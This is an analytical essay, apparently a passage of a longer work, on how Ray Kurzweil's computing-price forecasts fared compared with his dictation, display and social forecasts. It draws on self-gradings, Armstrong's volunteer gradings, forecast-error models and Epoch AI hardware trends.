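# Why Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecasts did better than his interface and social forecasts

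## Kurzweil's forecasts and how he made them

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author who has published dated forecasts of technology since 1990. He derives them from exponential trends, in which a quantity multiplies by a constant factor over equal periods of time, and above all from the long fall in the price of computing. His forecasts of how fast and cheap computers would become have a better reputation than his forecasts that people would dictate to their computers, wear displays in their glasses, or live differently as a result. One explanation is that a forecaster can use a trend to predict what machines will be able to do, but not when people will use them. Other explanations are that the trend may not continue at the same rate, or that the skill being forecast may never have depended much on computing power.

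### From product timing to published forecasts

Kurzweil came to forecasting through his products. He led the development of the first omni-font optical character recognition, software that reads print in almost any typeface, and used it in machines that read aloud to blind people. His later companies made music synthesizers and speech recognition software. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) traces his interest in trends to the 1970s, when he concluded that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, not because engineers cannot get them to work. Development takes years, so he argued that an invention has to make sense in the world that exists when it is finished. He therefore gathered data on processors, memory, magnetic storage and communications, and built models of how changes in them "rippled through markets and ultimately our social institutions".

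An inventor can use such a model just to decide when to start a project. If the curve shows that a chip fast enough for a reading machine will cost a tenth as much in four years, the inventor can start designing now, though the public may not want the product. Someone who publishes a forecast of how people will live has to predict both the chip and the public's response correctly.

Kurzweil's dated forecasts appear in four of his books. He wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) in the 1980s about the 1990s and 2000s, and its best-known forecast was that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has separate chapters for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is about the Singularity, a coming period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, which Kurzweil places around 2045.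 In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he keeps that date and still expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it will converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person.

The chapter for 2009 is the easiest to check because it contains many short claims about a single year. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 forecasts in the chapter and sorted them under ten headings, including education, communication, warfare, medicine and philosophy. The hardware forecasts that made his reputation are a small part of what he predicted. Only 26 of the 147 come under the heading for the computer itself, and several of those describe what people do with their computers.

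### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil justifies these forecasts with a thesis he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that basic measures of information technology grow exponentially and that this growth continues even when the underlying technology changes. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) attributes the growth to a feedback loop in which people use the best tools from one stage of technology to make the next, as when engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. A technology that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money, which speeds its development further. Kurzweil regards the loop as a continuation of biological evolution. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) summarizes his view that evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use that technology to create its successors.

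Kurzweil describes progress in any single way of building computers as an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. He counts five such technologies since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. As one technology nears its ceiling, researchers come under pressure to find another, as they did in the 1950s when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. The successive S-curves together form one continuing exponential. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end no later than 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. His argument rests on four past transitions and does not establish a date by which the next technology must be ready.

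Kurzweil also makes a stronger claim, that the growth of computing is doubly exponential, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. He plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Price-performance is the amount of computing, memory or bandwidth that a fixed sum buys, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line curved upward. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 he put the doubling time at one year.

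His derivation of this is short. It appears in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

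Putting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth:

W = W₀ e^(c₁c₂t)

He then adds N, the resources that the world spends on computation, and assumes that N also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times computing power, so that dW/dt = c₂NV, and the solution has one exponential inside another:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

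Kurzweil calls his starting assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, while his equation only adds them. The equations imply exponential growth if knowledge and computing power increase each other in this way, but they do not show that this happens in the world. The second exponential comes entirely from N, the spending on computers. That spending grows only while people and firms keep finding reasons to buy computers, so the law already includes demand, which Kurzweil assumes will rise smoothly.

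Kurzweil has since softened the claim. In the 2024 book he plots the price-performance of computers from 1939 to 2023 and calls the result a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, with a doubling about every sixteen months. A straight line on that scale is a single exponential, and sixteen months is slower than the one-year doubling he gave in 2001. Over a decade, the two rates differ by more than fivefold in total growth. He still treats the trend as unbroken, and his forecasts of capability need only that it continue at a known pace.

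### The limits Kurzweil sets

In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to "all of technology", adding that people could measure it most precisely in information-based technologies. By 2010 he had confined it to information technologies, such as computing, the Internet and the study of the genome and the brain. He reasoned that computing, storing or sending a bit uses so little material that shortages would not soon limit progress. When critics pointed out that razors had gone from one blade to two to four and asked where the eight-blade razor was, Kurzweil replied that shavers "are not (yet) an information technology".

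The "yet" means that the limit can shift. Kurzweil holds that the law applies to a technology once it becomes an information technology, and that medicine became one when scientists sequenced the human genome and began to test treatments on computers. Someone has to judge when a field has made this change, and the law supports a forecast about medicine only if that judgement is right.

He also says that the law does not reveal which project, company or technical standard will win in the market. In remarks in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said that his model gives an idea of "what's feasible at different points in time" but is not a crystal ball. In his 2001 essay, he says that human-level machine intelligence requires enough hardware, but that hardware alone does not make it feasible, because someone must also produce the software.

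### Five steps from a curve to daily life

A technology is "feasible" at a given date if it can do the task by then, whether or not people use it. Diffusion, or adoption, is the technology's spread among its possible users. By 2001, for example, Kurzweil had dictated most of a recent book to speech recognition software. The software was capable enough, at least for a patient author who had helped to build it, but almost everyone else typed.

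To get from a price curve to a picture of daily life, a forecaster starts with a measured trend and predicts what capability will exist by a given date, then what device will use it, that the device will become common, and how society will change as a result. The chapter on 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains forecasts at every step.

The forecast closest to a measured trend is that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. The formula that Kurzweil published in 2001 as a fit to twentieth-century machines gives about 600 billion for 2009. The difference is less than one doubling, which takes a year or so on this trend. A forecast like this depends on very little besides the trend continuing.

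Kurzweil was forecasting a capability when he said that dictation software would be far more accurate than human transcriptionists. Charts of chip prices don't include error rates, so the forecaster has to assume that accuracy will improve by a certain amount as computing gets cheaper, and that programmers will find the methods to achieve this.

One of the devices Kurzweil described was a pair of eyeglasses with a tiny laser that would project images onto the wearer's retinas, so that a virtual picture seemed to hover in front of the ordinary view. This forecast goes beyond his own limits because it specifies one display design over its competitors, and the law does not predict which design will succeed. Glasses also need a battery and optics that people will tolerate on their faces, and the price of computing does not determine either.

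Kurzweil's forecast that people would create the majority of text by dictation depends on common use. In 2005 he defined mass adoption as use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. The dictation forecast is harder to meet, because people must not only own the software but also choose it over a keyboard for most of what they write, even in offices and on trains.

One of Kurzweil's social forecasts concerned medicine. He predicted that diagnosis would almost always involve a human physician working with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge and, in this case, recognizes patterns in patients' data. Even if every doctor had an accurate program, this would not happen unless hospitals also reorganized their work around the programs. Looking back in 2010, Kurzweil himself quoted an account of such systems that mentioned the complexity of clinical workflows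 and the demands on staff time.

A forecast of social change usually depends on forecasts about computing prices, software and devices, so it carries their uncertainty as well as its own. It can be wrong even if computing prices change exactly as Kurzweil predicted. Kurzweil also gave a reason for caution about near dates. He wrote that people overestimate what is possible in the short term because they tend to leave out necessary details, and underestimate the long term because they ignore exponential growth. His forecasts for 2009 looked only about ten years ahead.

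Curves can sometimes forecast use. In the mid-1980s the Internet had tens of thousands of nodes, or connected computers, and the number was doubling every year, which implied tens of millions ten years later. Kurzweil points to this as growth that most observers missed. Because the curve counted connected machines, extending it forecast the Internet's spread directly, without a separate forecast of what the technology would be able to do. By contrast, when he defended his forecasts about dictation and display glasses in 2010, he cited product launches, app rankings and military users, but gave no count of users over time.

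The forecasts are also hard to sort because one entry can make claims at two steps. In the entry on dictation, Kurzweil predicts both that the software will be very accurate and that people will use it to produce most text. If the software became accurate but people kept typing, only the first claim would be true. Several people, including Kurzweil, have graded his forecasts, with very different results, and some of their disagreements are about which step a sentence belongs to. One critic marked the forecast of displays that project images onto the eye as false. Kurzweil replied that he had predicted only that such displays would exist and people would use them, not that they would be common, and he named models on sale in Japan and others used by the US Army.

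## How the forecasts scored, subject by subject

Published gradings of Kurzweil's forecasts vary widely. He puts his own accuracy for 2009 at 86 percent, two groups of volunteers put it at 42 and 30 percent, and a reviewer who used a different list of forecasts arrived at 7 percent. These totals combine all subjects, so they can't show whether he did better on hardware than on interfaces and social life. Showing that requires sorting the verdicts by subject, and the sorted results only partly support his reputation.

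### The overall scores

In his 2010 assessment, Kurzweil listed the 147 forecasts from the chapter on 2009, gave each a verdict and explained nearly all of the verdicts. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that a forecast had not come true by the end of 2009 but that he expected it to within a year or two. Counting these 12 as correct gives him 127 out of 147, or 86 percent. The three he marked wrong were that people would create most text by speaking, that intelligent roads would guide cars on long journeys, and that an American company would be worth a trillion dollars. For the last, he had Microsoft in mind and says he was partly joking.

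For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong asked outsiders to grade 172 statements from the same chapter as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers took part, and one rated all 172. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. A separate group on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for helping with good causes, graded more harshly, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

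These volunteers were not a random sample of informed people, and the 12-percentage-point gap between the two groups suggests how much the scores depend on the grader. But both groups gave scores far below 86 percent.

In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's forecasts for 2019. Thirty-four people gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. About half of the ratings were plainly false and another 15 percent weakly false, while only about 24 percent were on the true side. Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts therefore did worse than his ten-year ones, although his own view that people overestimate the near future and underestimate the distant one would suggest the opposite. The chapter on 2019 was also more ambitious, which may partly explain the lower score.

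The 7 percent figure comes from a 2022 review of well-known futurists, in which the reviewer graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's forecasts. Armstrong used a different list and a different standard, so the two scores are not directly comparable. The reviewer's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more useful than the score. He argues that Kurzweil expects exponential growth in nearly every field, overstates the evidence to fit, and looks at the shape of a curve without studying the process that produces it.

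The reviewer's best example is life expectancy. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the annual rise would exceed a year. According to the reviewer, the actual rise at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from preventing unusually early deaths, which cannot continue indefinitely. If this is right, the forecast failed because Kurzweil started from a growth rate that was too high and assumed that it would accelerate, regardless of whether people were willing to adopt any technology.

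### Kurzweil's replies to his critics

Kurzweil calls many reviews of his forecasts reasonable, but says a few critics have distorted his record, for instance by choosing forecasts that failed and ignoring most of the others. He notes that one commentator listed three accurate forecasts and five false ones, and left out nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil counts as successes. The complaint is fair for short articles, since anyone can find five failures in a list of 147, even by Kurzweil's own verdicts. It does not apply to Armstrong's gradings, which covered the whole chapter.

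Kurzweil also says that his forecasts were for particular decades, not single years, and that a forecast that comes true a little late should count. He gives the example of his 2002 bet of $20,000 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, a program fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor would then win the bet, but Kurzweil argues that his own picture of the future would still be the right one, because his critics expect such a machine to take centuries or never arrive.

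The argument works best for hardware. Kurzweil had forecast that by 2009 the top supercomputers would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate of the capacity of the human brain. One critic, looking at the speed, called this "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil, looking at the date, replied in 2010 that IBM was already building a machine of that speed, Sequoia, which would start work in 2012. It would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer of 2010. If speed doubles every year, it grows eightfold in three years, so a large shortfall in speed can amount to a short delay.

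A forecaster can estimate how late a missed forecast will come true only if the growth rate is known. Kurzweil had no such rate for dictation. He wrote in 2010 that people would probably not be creating most text by speech in several years, but might plausibly do so within ten. He gave no trend in use that readers could check either estimate against.

Allowing for delay also makes it easier for a forecast to succeed. Armstrong observed that most of the forecasts for 2019 would stay true once they came true, so the score should rise with time whether or not the dates were good. Some readers of his results suggested that Kurzweil was right about events but ten years early, or that he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. The forecasts for 2019 should mostly hold by 2029 if the first idea is right, and by 2039 if the second is. Armstrong doubted that the delay would be so consistent.

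### Kurzweil's own verdicts by subject

Kurzweil published no totals for his ten headings. Counting his verdicts gives the following.

| Heading | Forecasts | Correct | Essentially correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Correct or essentially correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The computer itself | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 85% |
| Education | 21 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 81% |
| Disabilities | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
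| Communication | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Business and economics | 19 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 74% |
| Politics and society | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| The arts | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 90% |
| Warfare | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Health and medicine | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 82% |
| Philosophy | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The scores by subject show no sign that Kurzweil was better at forecasting hardware than social change. The computer heading scores 85 percent, slightly below his overall figure, and politics, the arts and philosophy all score higher. However, several headings contain so few predictions that one verdict moves the percentage by ten points or more.

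The headings are a poor test, however, because the computer heading also covers dictation and where people keep their private files. A better test counts only the forecasts under that heading that describe machines, their parts or their connections, and leaves out those about what people do or what software can interpret. Twelve forecasts fit this rule, including those on processor speed, electronic memory, three-dimensional chips and wireless links. Kurzweil marked ten of the twelve, or 83 percent, as correct or essentially correct. The two exceptions were the forecasts of tiny ultrasonic loudspeakers and of machines built atom by atom.

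Twelve other forecasts, under seven headings, require a machine to understand speech. Kurzweil marked five of them (42 percent) as correct or essentially correct, compared with 112 of the remaining 123 (91 percent). By his own marks, then, his weakness outside hardware was in speech recognition rather than general. Speech recognition accounts for 8 percent of all the forecasts and 35 percent of those he marked as partly correct or wrong.

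### Forecasts of how many people would use something

Eleven of the 20 forecasts that Kurzweil marked as partly correct or wrong failed because of a word or phrase about how widespread something would be. He had written that diagnosis would "almost always" involve an expert system, that deaf people would "commonly" carry devices that turn speech into text, and that "virtually all" communication would be encrypted. In most of these cases, he says the technology existed but too few people used it. He explains that few deaf people carried the speech-to-text devices because the company with the necessary software had not yet tried to sell to them.

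Kurzweil often used words about extent, such as "most", "typically", "routinely" or "primarily", including in forecasts that he marked as correct. Under the heading for the computer, 16 of the 26 forecasts contain such a word or phrase, and he marked 14 of them, or 88 percent, as correct. He did the same for eight of the ten that contain none. At least under this heading, a claim about extent did not make a forecast more likely to fail by his standards, which weakens the evidence that he could forecast capability but not diffusion.

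His standards were generous, though. In several cases he gave himself credit because a product existed, when he had forecast that it would be in common use. He had forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and his evidence includes a jacket with 18 pockets for carrying gadgets. He marked as correct his forecast that computers would routinely include cameras and reliably identify their owners by their faces, while saying that face recognition was available "even if not widely used yet". He also marked as correct his forecast that telephone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images, although he noted that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer video calling on mobile phones.

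The remaining nine of the 20 forecasts failed, some because the technology did not work well enough. Synthetic voices did not yet sound fully human over long passages, and nobody had combined all the parts of the intelligent assistant he had described. Other failed forecasts had little to do with devices, such as those that economists would come to welcome falling prices and that workers would gain a right to continuing education.

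Kurzweil's verdicts on his own disability forecasts raise a different problem, because for six of the ten his evidence includes a product from a company he had founded. He had forecast a pocket-sized machine that reads print aloud to blind people, and his company put one on sale in 2008, so that verdict is fair. But building a product he had forecast shows that he can time a project, which he set out to do in the 1970s. It is weaker evidence that he can forecast what other people will make and use.

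### What the outside gradings add

Assessors agreed unanimously on five of the statements they rated in the 2019 forecasts, and judged all five false. These statements concerned three-dimensional calls, simulated touch and other forms of virtual reality. This fits Kurzweil's reputation for forecasting interfaces less well than hardware.

The two statements with the best scores were social forecasts, contrary to the pattern of hardware forecasts doing better, and both said that an existing problem would continue. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue averaged 1.3, and the statement that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about their privacy averaged 1.4. Some of the hardware forecasts for 2019 failed outright, such as the one that carbon nanotubes would replace silicon in chips. These examples are the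 extremes of a list of 105 statements, so they can't be used to calculate an average for each subject, but they do show that the social forecasts include some of Kurzweil's safest claims and the hardware forecasts some of his boldest.

One reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* after the end of 2019 thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, while his software forecasts were "generally much better", nearly the reverse of the usual pattern. The reader pointed to speech recognition, live captions and translation apps, which had become good only in the previous few years, and doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extrapolating the progress of the methods then in use. This was an impression from skimming the list, not a count. The judgment also depends on the date, since speech recognition was Kurzweil's worst subject when he graded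 himself in 2010 but looked like one of his better ones ten years later.

Another reader looked for hidden groups in the 2019 ratings with a principal component analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that account for most of the variation in a table of scores. If the ratings had divided mainly along one line, such as hardware against everything else, the first dimension should have accounted for a large share of the variation. It accounted for 14 percent, and the next three for 11, 9 and 8 percent. The reader found no clear clusters, although some of the smaller dimensions may have corresponded to batches of related statements, such as those on virtual reality.

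This is weak evidence against a simple division by subject. The analysis looked for scores that varied together and did not compare the average score of hardware statements with that of the others. The reader was also unsure whether they had used the software correctly.

The results make more sense when the forecasts are grouped by what they required. Kurzweil did well when he extended a measured trend by a few years or said that a familiar problem would persist. He did badly when a forecast required a new technology to work well and people to prefer it to what they already had, as with dictation and virtual reality. Both kinds of forecast appear under hardware and under social life, so sorting by subject gives mixed results.

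### How wording affects the score

Kurzweil graded three forecasts about dictation in the same document, and the grades depended heavily on the wording. He had forecast that "writers use voice-activated word processing", and he marked this as correct because the software was popular. He had also forecast that dictation software would produce most text and be more accurate than human transcriptionists, and he marked this as partly correct. In the chapter's passage on education, he had forecast only that people would create most text by speaking, and he marked this as wrong.

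The facts were the same in all three cases. Some people dictated, most typed, and the software had become accurate. The forecast about writers passed because it did not say how many writers would dictate. The one about the majority of text earned partial credit because it included a claim about accuracy. The one in the education passage failed because it made only the claim about use. A grader who saw just one of these sentences would judge Kurzweil's understanding of dictation very differently depending on which one it was.

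Readers of Armstrong's results noticed the same problem. One complained that Kurzweil called something "common" if it was on sale at all, regardless of its price or how many people had it. Another suggested that volunteers may not have known about the newest products, while Kurzweil may have thought new products were more widespread than they were. That reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how far their ratings moved, to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about what words meant.

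### Forecasts with several conditions

Many of the forecasts about daily life are conjunctive, meaning that they come true only if several conditions all hold. Kurzweil forecast that students would typically have a computer of their own, that it would be a thin tablet, that it would weigh less than a pound, and that it would have a very high-resolution display. Suppose that each of these four conditions had an 80 percent chance of being met and that they were independent of one another. The chance that all four would be met is

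0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The conditions were probably not independent, since a company that can make a good tablet can probably also make it thin. The chance of meeting all of them would be 80 percent if they always succeeded or failed together, but only 20 percent if no two ever failed together. Adding conditions generally makes a forecast less likely to come true, even when each condition is likely.

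The way a grader treats the four conditions then has a large effect on the score. A grader who counts them as four separate forecasts should expect to mark 80 percent of them true. One who wants the whole description to be right should expect to pass such forecasts 41 percent of the time. One who gives some credit if any condition holds will almost never fail them, because the chance that at least one holds is

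1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998

A forecast with a single condition, such as the speed of a $1,000 computer, would pass 80 percent of the time under all three rules. So even if a forecaster were equally good at judging tablets and processors, a strict grader would score the tablet forecasts much lower than the processor forecasts, and a lenient grader would score them higher.

Kurzweil marked the forecast about students as essentially correct. He cited a survey in which 97 percent of American college students owned a computer, but that figure included every kind of computer. His example of a suitable tablet was Apple's iPad, which went on sale in 2010 and weighed a pound and a half. He treated weight as the main condition still unmet, but his evidence also did not show that students typically owned tablets.

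Part of Kurzweil's reputation may come from how many claims each forecast combines. His hardware forecasts often contain one number, while his forecasts about interfaces and daily life tend to describe a whole scene, and a strict reader will find something wrong with most scenes. This is partly a fault in the grading, but it also reflects a real difficulty, because someone who plans a product or a policy around such a scene needs all of it to come true.

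### Splitting and repeating forecasts

Graders can reduce the problem of conjunction by splitting a forecast into parts, but they then have to decide where to split it. Kurzweil counted 147 forecasts in one chapter, while Armstrong used 172 statements for the same chapter. Kurzweil also split sentences, such as one about computers that translate speech and serve as telephones, which he made into two entries. This let him mark the telephone part as fully correct, although the translation part was only essentially correct.

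Splitting a forecast into separate statements can also count one mistake many times. A reader of Armstrong's results gave the example of four statements, three of which depend on the fourth. If the fourth fails, a grader who separates them records four failures, while Kurzweil might record one. Similarly, several of the five statements about 2019 that all the assessors rejected depend on the same technology, a convincing simulation of touch. The five therefore provide less evidence than five unrelated failures would, and they make virtual reality look worse in a count of statements than in a count of technologies.

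Repetition can also help Kurzweil. He forecast under both communication and the arts that simulated touch would still be limited in 2009, and he marked both forecasts correct. Another reader pointed out that a forecaster could turn Moore's law into any number of successes by forecasting the speed of laptops, then of supercomputers, then of programs that run on them. These forecasts would nearly all succeed or fail together.

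None of the gradings accounts for how hard each forecast was. Armstrong considered even 30 percent accuracy much better than chance, because many of the forecasts were specific. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance of success, the answer was that it was a subjective impression. It would be more useful to compare Kurzweil's forecasts with what other informed people expected at the time. One reader suggested asking non-experts which of his next forecasts they believed, then checking ten years later whether he had done better than they had.

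Without such a comparison, an easy forecast can make up for the failure of a hard one. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. He treated this as one forecast and marked it wrong. One of Armstrong's volunteers rated the two halves separately, marking the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true, but was uneasy about crediting the second half because it seemed trivial.

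## Forecasting the price of computing

In 1999, Kurzweil forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and by his own reckoning it did. His forecast for 2019, made in the same book by the same method, was too high by a factor of several hundred on the most direct comparison. Kurzweil assumed too fast a rate of growth, and because such an error compounds in an exponential forecast, one that is nearly right can be badly wrong ten years later.

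### Extending a line on a logarithmic scale

Suppose that a dollar buys an amount of computing Q₀ in year t₀, and that this amount doubles every D years. In a later year t, a dollar buys

Q = Q₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/D)

Taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives a straight line with a slope of 1/D doublings per year:

log₂ Q = log₂ Q₀ + (t − t₀)/D

A forecaster plots past price-performance on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, and extends the line that fits the data. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Over ten years, price-performance grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years and 1,024-fold if it doubles every year.

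The same equation converts a shortfall in speed into a delay. If the best machine at a given price is S times slower than forecast, machines at that price will reach the forecast speed D × log₂ S years later, provided the trend continues. An eightfold shortfall is three doublings, so the delay is three years if D is one year and six years if D is two.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well this kind of extrapolation would have worked in the past. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped the rest, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose these using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so the test probably overstates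 the method's accuracy a little.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ the average yearly change and nₜ a random shock, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

In a random walk, each shock has a lasting effect on the cost from which later changes start, so costs don't return to a fixed trend line after an unusual year. The forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost and add the average yearly change, estimated from the past m years, for each of the τ years ahead.

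If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error of the forecast is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, because the forecaster repeats that mistake in every year of the forecast. With five past changes, the bracket equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of the bracket, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one.

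Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, giving the method data only up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, each from six consecutive years of costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that persist, so that a good year tends to follow another good year. When they added this persistence as a single number shared by all technologies, the model matched the errors at nearly all horizons. They had chosen the number to fit those errors, but a single number might not have fitted all twenty horizons. At the longest horizons, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast, but few of the records were long enough to test this.

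Computer hardware was among the fastest-improving technologies in the data. Costs halved about every 17 months for transistors, 18 months for memory chips and 14 months for hard disk storage. The cost of most of the chemicals fell by 10 percent a year or less. The technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly shocks, so their trends were less precise.

For transistors, the full model implies that a typical ten-year forecast will be wrong by a factor of about three. The forecast would be that a dollar will buy about 150 times as many transistors after ten years, with a two-in-three chance that the true figure falls between about 50 and 470. But transistors improved so fast that a threefold error amounts to little more than two years of progress. Kurzweil's habit of treating a large shortfall in speed as a short delay is therefore reasonable as long as the predicted rate of improvement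 is right.

Such a forecast can be based on cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the law on 51 products and technologies. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, cost changes at a constant rate μ = ωr, where ω is the strength of the link between production and cost, and Wright's law gives the same forecast as a simple time trend. Production of most of the products did grow at a fairly steady exponential rate, so the data seldom show which method forecasts better. The forecasts would differ if sales stalled, because costs would keep falling under the time trend but not under Wright's law. That matters for Kurzweil,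 whose derivation assumes that spending on computers keeps growing. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a lower price can increase production.

### The rate behind the 2019 forecast

Kurzweil forecast that in 2019 a $4,000 computing device, in 1999 dollars, would roughly match the human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second. Future and Cosmos (2019), a blog post checking his forecasts for that year, quotes the sentence from page 203 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to indi.ca's *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, the book's main text gives the price as $4,000, but its timeline gives $1,000. The $4,000 figure gives Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt because it is easier to meet.

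Twenty million billion calculations for $4,000 is 5,000 trillion for $1,000. Since he had forecast one trillion for $1,000 in 2009, the two forecasts together imply a 5,000-fold gain in ten years:

log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 doublings

120 months ÷ 12.3 ≈ 9.8 months per doubling

If the timeline gives the right price, the gain is 20,000-fold and the doubling time is about eight and a half months.

Kurzweil used a similar rate elsewhere. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that the computing a dollar buys had grown a billionfold since he was a student and would do so again in the next 25 years. A billionfold gain is about 30 doublings, or one every ten months over 25 years. The first billionfold gain had taken about forty years, or sixteen months per doubling, so he expected much faster progress than before. A timeline of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German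 computing magazine, gives 10 million billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2020. Reaching that from a trillion in 2009 also requires a doubling about every ten months.

The forecast was ambitious even by Kurzweil's own standards. At the one-year doubling time he gave in 2001, a $4,000 machine would have reached about 4 million billion calculations per second in 2019, a fifth of what he forecast. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, only DNA sequencing improved as fast as the forecast required, and its record was short and the most erratic of the 53. In their model for transistors, a 5,000-fold gain in ten years would be about three standard deviations above the trend, a chance of roughly one in a thousand. These odds are only a rough guide to the price of computing, which also fell because transistors became faster.

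### Measured rates

The closest measurements of the same quantity are for graphics processors, chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Companies designed them to draw images for games, and researchers later used them to train AI systems. The research group Epoch AI compiled the prices and speeds of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, and found that the calculations per second that a dollar bought doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for processors common in machine learning research and 2.95 years for the best-value processor on sale each month. Epoch AI suspected that the machine learning figure was low partly because laboratories had started to buy better processors, and considered about two and a half years the most reliable estimate.

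In a newer analysis, Epoch AI followed 24 kinds of AI chip from 2023 to the end of 2025 and weighted each by how much buyers spent on it. Performance per dollar rose by 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It grew about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In November 2026, the dashboard in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still showed a doubling time of 1.7 years. This analysis and the earlier one use different chips and measures of performance, so the shorter doubling time does not establish that progress has sped up.

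| Rate | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 | 9.8 months | 5,000-fold |
| Kurzweil's rate in 2001 | 1 year | 1,000-fold |
| Kurzweil's rate in 2024 | 16 months | 180-fold |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 55-fold |
| Machine learning processors, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 2.07 years | 28-fold |
| All graphics processors, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 2.46 years | 17-fold |
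| Best-value processors, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 2.95 years | 10-fold |

Even Huang's law, an optimistic rule named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, implies slower progress than Kurzweil forecast. It holds that graphics processors become 25 times faster every five years, or about 625 times faster in ten.

### What the computers of 2009 and 2019 could do

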